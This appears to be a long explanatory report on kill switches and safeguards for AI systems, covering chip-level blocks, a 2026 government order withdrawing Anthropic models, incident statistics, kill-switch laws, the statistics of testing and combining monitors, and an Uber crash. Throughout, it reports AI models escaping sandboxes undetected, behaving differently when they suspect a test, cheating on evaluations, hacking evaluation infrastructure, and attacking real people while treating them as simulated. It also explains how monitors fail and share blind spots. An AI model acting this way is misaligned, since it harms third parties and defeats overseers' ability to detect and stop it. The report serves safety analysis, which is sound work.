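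The blocks have to be built into new chips, so they would not affect chips already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that some existing chips could check licences within a year through their firmware, the basic software built into them, but this check would be easier to defeat by tampering with the hardware. A manufacturer could secretly weaken the blocks, so inspectors would have to take apart a sample of finished chips. A flaw in the cryptography could let attackers forge licences, so Petrie recommends mixing several designs in each chip.

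Even if a switch for disabling chips works perfectly, whoever authorises its use must know which chips are running a rogue agent and which are running, for example, a hospital's software. Otherwise, they must also stop many chips that are doing harmless work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler option, in which a chip with an expired licence keeps running at reduced capacity. This would reduce the damage from a mistaken shutdown but might leave a dangerous system enough computing power to continue.

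### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US government order in June 2026 showed how broad a shutdown can become when the operator cannot narrow it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees.

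Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that its other models stayed available, but that the order amounted to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the one demonstration of how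 to exploit a vulnerability, and every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce it. That is strong evidence that this particular demonstration added little danger, though it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion.

The order's legal basis may explain its odd scope. The government did not publish it, but Rozenshtein thinks officials probably used export-control rules, which let them require a licence by letter without the usual consultation. He calls it the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and doubts that remote use of a model clearly counts as an export. Such rules distinguish foreigners from Americans, but a way around the safeguards works equally well for both. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem.

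A stop based on what the model was doing would have matched the danger better. Fable 5 already diverted flagged cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could perhaps have diverted all cybersecurity requests for a time and left other uses unaffected. This would have depended on its classifiers recognising those requests, which was the point in dispute. Even an imperfect version might have been worth considering before a complete withdrawal.

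The government began restoring access on 26 June, when it approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. Perez notes that the restoration was gradual and depended on evidence, whereas laws on stopping AI barely address how to restart it.

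### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Such stops are unusual. Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents, and resolved their disagreements by a procedure he had chosen in advance. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

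In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, no person or mechanism stopped the system. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. Of the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off the system in 34. Only 32 came from a technical mechanism inside the system, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

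Where no stop occurred, Perez asked whether one had been possible. In 340 cases someone could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing. He classified the missing element as legal if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use, and as technical if someone would have had to build it:

| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
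|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern also reverses for agentic systems, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This suggests that new legal powers would help most with harms such as defamation and biased decisions, while agents still need better technical means of stopping them. But 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles and only six involved software agents, so the study offers little direct evidence about the agents that most concern AI researchers. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped.

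The classifications are also uncertain. The two language models agreed 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Some agreement happens by chance, especially when most incidents belong in one category. On a scale that corrects for this, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the classification of five.

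He has no figure for how well they agreed on whether the missing element was legal or technical. One of his rules also favours the legal explanation. It treats harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, even though no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. Reclassifying 191 of the 506 legal gaps as technical would make most of the missing elements technical. The difference between physical and other harms is large enough to be more convincing than the overall total.

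Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle, but this means little because he counted a stop as possible even if the technology for it did not yet exist. The 80% figure also does not measure a rate for AI failures in general, because people are less likely to report a problem that someone quietly stopped before it did any harm.

The 340 unused stops are less surprising given how pilots behave. A landing approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high when it passes a set height. Airline rules then generally require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs and tries again. Crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches, although they have trained for it and need nobody's permission.

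A go-around uses fuel and time and carries some risk of its own, and a crew close to the runway may expect to correct the problem. Most such landings end safely, which makes the next crew more likely to continue. The low rate of go-arounds may also mean that the rule is too strict and covers many approaches that a competent crew can fix. In either case, having a way to stop and a written threshold for using it did not ensure that crews used it. AI companies face a similar temptation to continue. Vermeer tells Hall that they have poor incentives to use a kill switch, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and puts them behind competitors.

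### The rules in December 2026

Governments have made few rules about stopping AI. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or make it stoppable. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system in operation. None of the instruments in force covers an agent's servers, chips or power supply.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring them to a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state or allow public authorities to use the stop procedure themselves. A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it relies largely on the provider's instructions to judge this. National authorities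 can order a dangerous system off the market. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model and, if the provider refuses, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life. This process is fast in principle, but the law does not say which agency should act. Vietnamese authorities can require a company to suspend a system after a serious incident.

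The US has no federal law for stopping a running AI system. The best-known proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular kind of use, or shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

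The bill's triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The death and damage thresholds are easy to check but are met late. If damage doubled every day and a shutdown took three days to carry out, an order given at $100 million would take effect when damage had reached $800 million. Loss of control could trigger an order earlier, but officials would probably find it harder to establish.

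Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model above a set size, and that defying an order could cost them up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue from the model for a company earning $500 million a year, but only about 15% of it for a company earning $50 billion, which might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, would avoid this.

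The bill might not help in the Brown University scenario, because the hacking firm could be too small to be covered and the original developer has no control over the modified agent. Perez adds that none of the bill's measures covers servers, chips or electricity. But he credits the bill with requiring developers to preserve the model and its records after a stop, which investigators would need.

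Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a Senate bill and a second House bill on kill switches, and to an executive order that California's governor issued on 18 September 2026 to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents but don't give anyone the power to stop a model.

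The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Hale's report *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) takes its title from the objection that a national switch would not protect the UK from systems built in the US. That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but a government could still use one to stop a system running in its own data centres, wherever the developer was based.

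### Who should be able to order a stop

The main argument for giving governments the power to shut systems down is that a company pays for a shutdown itself, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the system keeps running. A government could also coordinate a shutdown that requires several companies to act at once. Agencies can usually act faster than courts, as the US aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that the need is urgent because advanced models are already hacking other companies without authorisation.

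Opponents fear that the power could do more harm than good. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) compares the scenarios behind the House bill to science fiction. A switch could cause a disaster if an attacker seized it or an official used it by mistake, and the potential damage is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than organisations can protect themselves against the risks.

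A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to apply the June controls to other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the motive was political.

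A broad shutdown order can be costly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another to the same effect. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The judge's objection would also apply to an order that halted every advanced model because one had escaped.

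The June withdrawal weakens the case for giving officials no power to stop a model, since the government stopped one anyway by using a law meant for something else. Anthropic itself accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Writing the rules is harder. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who decides and too little on how to carry out the decision.

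Perez proposes that companies keep the ability to stop an agent at every level, that officials have emergency authority over infrastructure, and that regulators and independent evaluators have access to the evidence. Lawmakers could also put a time limit on emergency orders. For example, an official might be able to suspend one model for three days on fairly weak evidence but need a court's approval to extend the order. A false stop would then last three days at most, so the official could act early without risking a long shutdown. But if the court needed a week to understand the evidence, a dangerous system could be running again before the court ruled.

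## Testing and combining safeguards that are rarely needed

An operator who tunes a safeguard by experience sees every false stop but almost no missed dangers. Suppose a company's monitor needlessly halts its agents 20 times a year, and the danger it guards against arises about once in 50 years. The company raises the threshold, and the false stops fall to five a year. Even if the monitor can no longer detect the danger, there is a 90% chance the danger won't arise in the next five years, so the change will look like a success. The company may then raise the threshold again.

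### What clean trials can prove

The company could test the monitor instead of waiting. If a safeguard fails in a fraction r of independent trials, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that

r < 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, a tester needs 300 trials without a failure to show that a safeguard's failure rate is below 1%, and three million to show that it is below one in a million. If one trial fails, the three million rises to about 4.7 million. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) adds that the trials must be independent and that the rule for accepting a result must stay the same throughout.

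Two papers from 1993 explained what such numbers mean for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA studied systems, such as flight control, that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of running without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the program, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once. They concluded that nobody can establish such reliability by testing.

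Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. If all you know about a program is that it has run for a year without failing, you should give it only about an even chance of running another year without failure. They doubted that other evidence, such as careful development, could make up for so large a gap.

By staging attacks, testers can estimate a very small risk with relatively few trials. The risk of a missed attack is the chance that an attack happens multiplied by the share of attacks the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all of 300 staged attacks, its miss rate is probably below 1%. If real attacks occur in at most one session in 10,000, the risk of a missed attack is then below one in a million per session.

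This works only if the staged attacks resemble real ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor that detects cheating by AI models on examples that people had found by hand. It warns that its counts of cheating are minimum figures, because the monitor may miss cases. People tend to find the obvious examples first, so such a test can make a monitor look better than it is.

It is also easy to underestimate a failure rate by counting trials in which the failure could not have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases, or one in 120 million, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. But in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do so. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which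 Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three cases, or one in 47,000.

Even those 141,000 transcripts were not independent trials. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The safety of the next batch depends mostly on whether somebody has made a similar mistake, which is hard to judge from past transcripts, however many there are.

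### Why the evidence goes out of date

The rule of three assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. That is a safer assumption for a pressure valve, which may stay on much the same tank for decades, than for an AI monitor, which may have to check a new model every few months. Yampolskiy and Fox warned early on, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, that an advanced AI might behave dangerously in situations unlike any its developers had used to train or test it.

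METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September, 84 days later, and METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. To complete three million trials in 84 days, a tester would have to run nearly 36,000 a day. Automated tests could run at that rate, but tests that need a person or a realistic company network could not. METR also found that its tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, so testers may not know how capable an agent their safeguard has to stop.

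A new model can change a monitor's miss rate even if the monitor stays the same. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

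The increase may partly reflect greater skill at escaping rather than at avoiding detection. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated steps. But a company that had set its threshold using the older models would have missed many more escapes than it expected.

### Models that suspect a test

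A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the institute's findings from pre-release model tests. In one such test, 凤凰网科技 reports, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. But if a model hid its dangerous behaviour whenever it considered the possibility, only 4% of the runs would be informative. Three million clean runs would then count as 120,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000.

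The evidence on how much this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. The September 25 paper highlights from the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier* describe an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misconduct from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested.

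Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made those choices better or worse. The objection is fair, since a user needs to know how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model because the model talked about being tested so often.

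The opposite mistake, treating real targets as simulated, is also dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss misconduct in a test just because the model thought nothing was real.

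Testers can build tests from records of real work, so that a model is less likely to recognise them as tests. Developers can also leave a margin for error. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a developer whose tests show a miss rate of 1% might design the rest of the system to cope with 5%. Nobody can calculate the right margin from the tests alone, because the tests may be misleading.

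### Voting among monitors

Designers combine several monitors because no single one can be shown to be good enough. Suppose each monitor misses a fraction p of harmful actions and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones, and the monitors' errors are independent.

Suppose each monitor misses a harmful action with probability p and flags a harmless one with probability f, and the monitors err independently. If the system stops when either of two monitors raises an alarm, it misses a harmful action only when both monitors miss it, so its miss rate is p². Its false-stop rate is about 2f, because either monitor can stop a harmless action by mistake. If the system stops only when at least two of three monitors raise an alarm, an error requires at least two monitors to make the same mistake. There are three possible pairs, so the miss rate is about 3p² and the false-stop rate is about 3f².

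With p = 10% and f = 1%, the results are:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Two-stage monitors, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, block an action only if both stages agree. Two-of-three voting misses fewer dangers and raises fewer false alarms than a single monitor, but the operator has to pay for three monitors. Voting also lets engineers take one monitor offline for testing while the other two keep working. They must decide beforehand whether either of those two can stop the system alone during the test or both must agree.

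The choice between one-of-two and two-of-three depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each kind of error is. In the table, one-of-two catches 1.8 percentage points more of the harmful actions but stops almost 2 points more of the harmless ones. If one action in a million is harmful, the extra false stops are worthwhile only if a missed stop is at least 1.1 million times as bad as a false one. That could be true if the missed action causes a catastrophe, but hardly if it only breaks a program build.

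### Failures that several safeguards share

These calculations are too optimistic if the monitors tend to fail together. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several safeguards at once, such as a power cut that stops both a monitor and its backup.

If two layers of protection each fail 1% of the time, and fail independently, both fail in 0.01% of cases. But if a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both, that cause alone makes both fail in 0.1% of cases. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each layer, coincide by chance in only about 0.008% of cases, so both layers fail in about 0.11% of cases, 11 times as often as if they were independent. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to 0.10%, whereas cutting the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth of each layer's total would reduce it to 0.02%.

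Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. With 300 clean trials of each layer, a tester can show that each fails less than 1% of the time, but showing that both fail together less than 0.01% of the time takes 30,000 clean trials of the pair. Butler and Finelli made this objection to systems that run several separately written programs and compare their answers. Engineers who multiply the programs' failure rates are assuming that the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm that assumption when failure rates are very low.

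Monitors built on the same base model are likely to share many failures. An attack whose wording misleads one may well mislead another, and a second copy with the same instructions adds almost nothing. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) compare this to digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. They warn that a language model used as a checker often has the same blind spots as the model it checks. They work for a company that builds an alternative, but independent research supports the warning. Tan cites Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found substantially correlated errors. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies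 had made them, so buying a second monitor from another developer may help less than an operator would hope.

A weaker monitor of a different kind can therefore be the better addition. Suppose a company's main monitor misses 10% of attacks, and a second monitor built on the same model also misses 10%. If half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness they share and the rest overlap only by chance, the pair misses about 5.3%. A simple program that blocks connections to unlisted addresses might miss 20% of attacks, but for unrelated reasons, so it and the main monitor together would miss only 2%.

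Safeguards can also share a weakness in how people set them up. The tests behind the four Claude incidents ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have. Like OpenAI's test in July, they relied heavily on isolation, which the misconfiguration had removed. Evaluation awareness could also distort the tests of every layer at once, because an agent that recognises staged attacks might make all the layers look more effective than they are.

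### Levels of defence

Nuclear engineers arrange different kinds of protection in levels, so that each level deals with what the previous one failed to prevent. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applies this to AI:

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Passive safety built into the reactor | Goals and a structure that make harm unlikely |
| Active control | Detectors that trigger rods to drop and absorb neutrons | Limits on the AI's abilities, and circuit breakers |
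| Barriers | A concrete structure around the reactor | Isolation from the outside world |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone of 30 kilometres | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

Turchin considers the second level the most important, by analogy with a nuclear plant, whose outer defences would do little against a runaway reaction. The circuit breakers should detect the "treacherous turn", the moment when an AI decides to act against its operators. He argues that an AI cannot hide its plans until it has decided to, so the decision itself may be visible, though perhaps for only a millisecond.

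This requires reasoning that a monitor can read, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models it had tested before was about six minutes. A model with this ability might reach such a decision before writing anything the monitor can read.

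Turchin lists more than 50 measures and thinks that many independent ones could give a fairly high chance of containing an AI of human ability, though not a superintelligence. Independence is hard to achieve. A reactor's control rods and concrete shell fail for different physical reasons, but most of an AI's safeguards are software, and one capable agent can attack them all. If a flaw in a shared login system let an AI bypass 40 of these measures, those 40 together would give little more protection than one.

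He also suggests using the most capable systems as rarely as possible. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic error, 1,000 uses have about a 90% chance of causing none. But showing that the error rate is that low takes 30,000 trials without a catastrophic error, 30 times the number of planned uses. If the trials are as dangerous as real use, they create the risk that limiting use was meant to avoid, and if they are safer, they may not predict what happens in real use. Limiting use still reduces the risk, even if nobody knows how much risk remains.

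### Finding out what needs configuring

People have to know that a setting exists before they can choose it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use in aviation and other dangerous industries, can help identify these settings. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what information comes back. The last two steps are to ask how each command could be unsafe and what could cause that.

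For the command "halt the agent", there are four possibilities:

- Nobody gives the command when it is necessary, which is a missed stop.
- Someone gives it when nothing is wrong, which is a false stop.
- It comes too late, too early or in the wrong order, such as before a clean-up program has its own key.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long, for example because someone restarts the agent before finding the cause.

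Each possibility identifies a setting the company must choose. For example, if the night engineer could mistake an alarm for part of a planned test and halt the agent too late, the company must decide how long the engineer may investigate before the software halts the agent automatically. OpenAI introduced this kind of time limit only after its staff explained away an alert in June 2026. A search for broken parts would not have revealed the problem, because the detector had worked and the people reading it had done their jobs.

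Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that this is why older methods fall short for AI. Those methods work best when accidents come from broken components and the system does not learn or change. The paper provides prompts for finding the causes of loss of control in each part of a control loop, including the sensors, the delays and the controller's model of the situation. It tests them on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The framework covers one simple loop and leaves out groups of agents and systems that alter their own training, so it would not yet capture an event like the July intrusion.

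*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses STPA and two related methods to study a typical AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's own systems. The study draws on safety policies and other public documents, which describe monitors, sandboxes and access controls in some detail but often don't name the person in charge. They identify someone who can widen an agent's deployment, but nobody who can narrow it, pause or restrict the agent, or write the rules that the sandbox enforces.

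Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned these roles without publishing them, and that other analysts might draw the control structure differently. But people inside a company can easily check for these gaps. Failing to assign the power to pause an agent is a serious gap because it could delay a stop however good the monitor is.

Their analysis also identifies delays that could make a correct decision useless, such as a 30-minute wait before monitoring reports a problem. The company could speed up the monitoring, slow down the agent, or require approval for actions that nobody can undo within half an hour. STPA does not rank these options or provide a probability for the cost rule. Carlucci and colleagues chose such methods partly because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate that probability.

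Safeguards also decay during ordinary work. Reviewers get used to approving an agent's code, exceptions to the access rules accumulate, and a more capable model replaces the one for which the company set its thresholds. Together, these changes can leave the safeguards poorly calibrated and less independent of one another, even if no single change looks dangerous. One constraint in the analysis is that safeguards must always match the abilities of the model in use. To meet it, a company would have to repeat its staged attacks whenever it changes the model, and give someone the authority to delay the new model if the safeguards fail.

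## Why the same safeguards must handle poor performance and catastrophe

There are several reasons to think that a company that lets a coding agent work on its systems will have to use the same safeguards against poor performance, such as broken builds, and catastrophic outcomes, rather than a separate set for each. If so, an engineer who adjusts a threshold to reduce needless interruptions also changes the company's protection against disaster.

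### Reasons for the claim

Early signs of a mistake and of a disaster can look alike. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had been acting against real people and organisations, apparently in the same test in which Mythos 5 attempted its supply-chain attack. A badly written script could have caused the same transfers. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two tasks. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

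An ordinary fault can also set off the dangerous behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

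Ordinary faults supply nearly all the data for tuning safeguards. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's cheating rate as 14.1%. At that rate, 1,000 runs contain about 141 examples, which is enough to estimate what share of them a monitor misses. Developers have no comparable set of AI catastrophes, so they have to tune a monitor on common misconduct and hope that it also catches the first steps of something much worse.

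People switch off safeguards that get in their way. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system feared pilots would do this, and many users of Claude Code have done it. A monitor meant to prevent catastrophes must therefore keep false stops rare enough to be tolerable in everyday work, even if the harm from a catastrophe would justify many more of them.

Finally, an error in specifying a goal that is only a nuisance in a weak system can be a disaster in a strong one. Suppose a company rewards an agent for making software tests pass. A weak agent might delete a failing test, and an engineer would notice and put it back. An agent with strong hacking skills might break into the server that records the results, and into any other system in its way. In both cases, the company has rewarded passing tests when it wanted working software. AISI similarly says that the consequences of cheating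 could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

### One threshold for two very different losses

Under the cost rule, guarding against poor performance and guarding against catastrophe can require conflicting thresholds for stopping the system. Suppose a false stop costs 10. If a missed fault costs 1,000, the operator should stop whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%. If a missed catastrophe costs a billion, the operator should stop whenever the probability of a catastrophe exceeds about one in a hundred million.

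No monitor can measure a probability as small as one in a hundred million. To check that a given score means a risk below that level, a team would need about 300 million independent cases with that score and no catastrophe among them.

Many actions risk both poor performance and catastrophe. Suppose an action has a 0.2% chance of causing an ordinary fault and a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe. Continuing has an expected loss of 2 units from the fault and 100 from the catastrophe, while stopping loses about 10. The operator should stop, almost entirely because of an outcome 20,000 times less likely than the fault. But if the chance of catastrophe is really one in a billion, it adds only 1 unit to the expected loss, and the operator should continue. The right decision depends on whether the chance is one in ten million or one in a billion, which nobody can measure.

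Using either threshold for everything works badly. With the 1% threshold, the operator would allow an action with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, accepting an expected loss of 5 million to avoid a loss of 10. With the threshold of one in a hundred million, the operator would have to stop nearly everything, because hardly any action can be shown to be that safe. If the agents take a million actions a day, stopping them would lose about 10 million a day.

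The operator can make the problem easier by limiting how much harm an agent is able to do:

| Worst possible loss | Stop when its probability exceeds | Clean cases needed to check this |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 101 | about 300 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 billion | about 1 in 100 million | about 300 million |

If restricted access reduces the worst loss from a billion to a million, the threshold rises a thousandfold, to a level that large automated tests can check.

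Cheaper responses also help because they can be worth using even when the probability of catastrophe is too small to measure. Suppose an extra check costs 0.1 per action and prevents half of all catastrophes. It is worth running on every action if more than one action in five billion would lead to a catastrophe. The operator still has to guess whether the rate is that high, but running the check unnecessarily costs only 0.1 per action rather than 10.

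### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal accident in 2018 shows how a company can weaken an emergency response in order to avoid false stops. On the evening of 18 March, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the car's software did:

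| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software reclassified her as a bicycle and assumed that it was not moving |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and began to suppress braking |
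| 0.2 | The suppression ended, an alarm sounded, and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Every time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber's designers also had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The settings for an emergency then took over. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could cause "unnecessary extreme maneuvers". If the car could still avoid the collision after that second without exceeding the limits, it would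 brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to keep ordinary braking smooth. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was doing 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from the woman. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39. If the braking had built up no faster than Uber's limit allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

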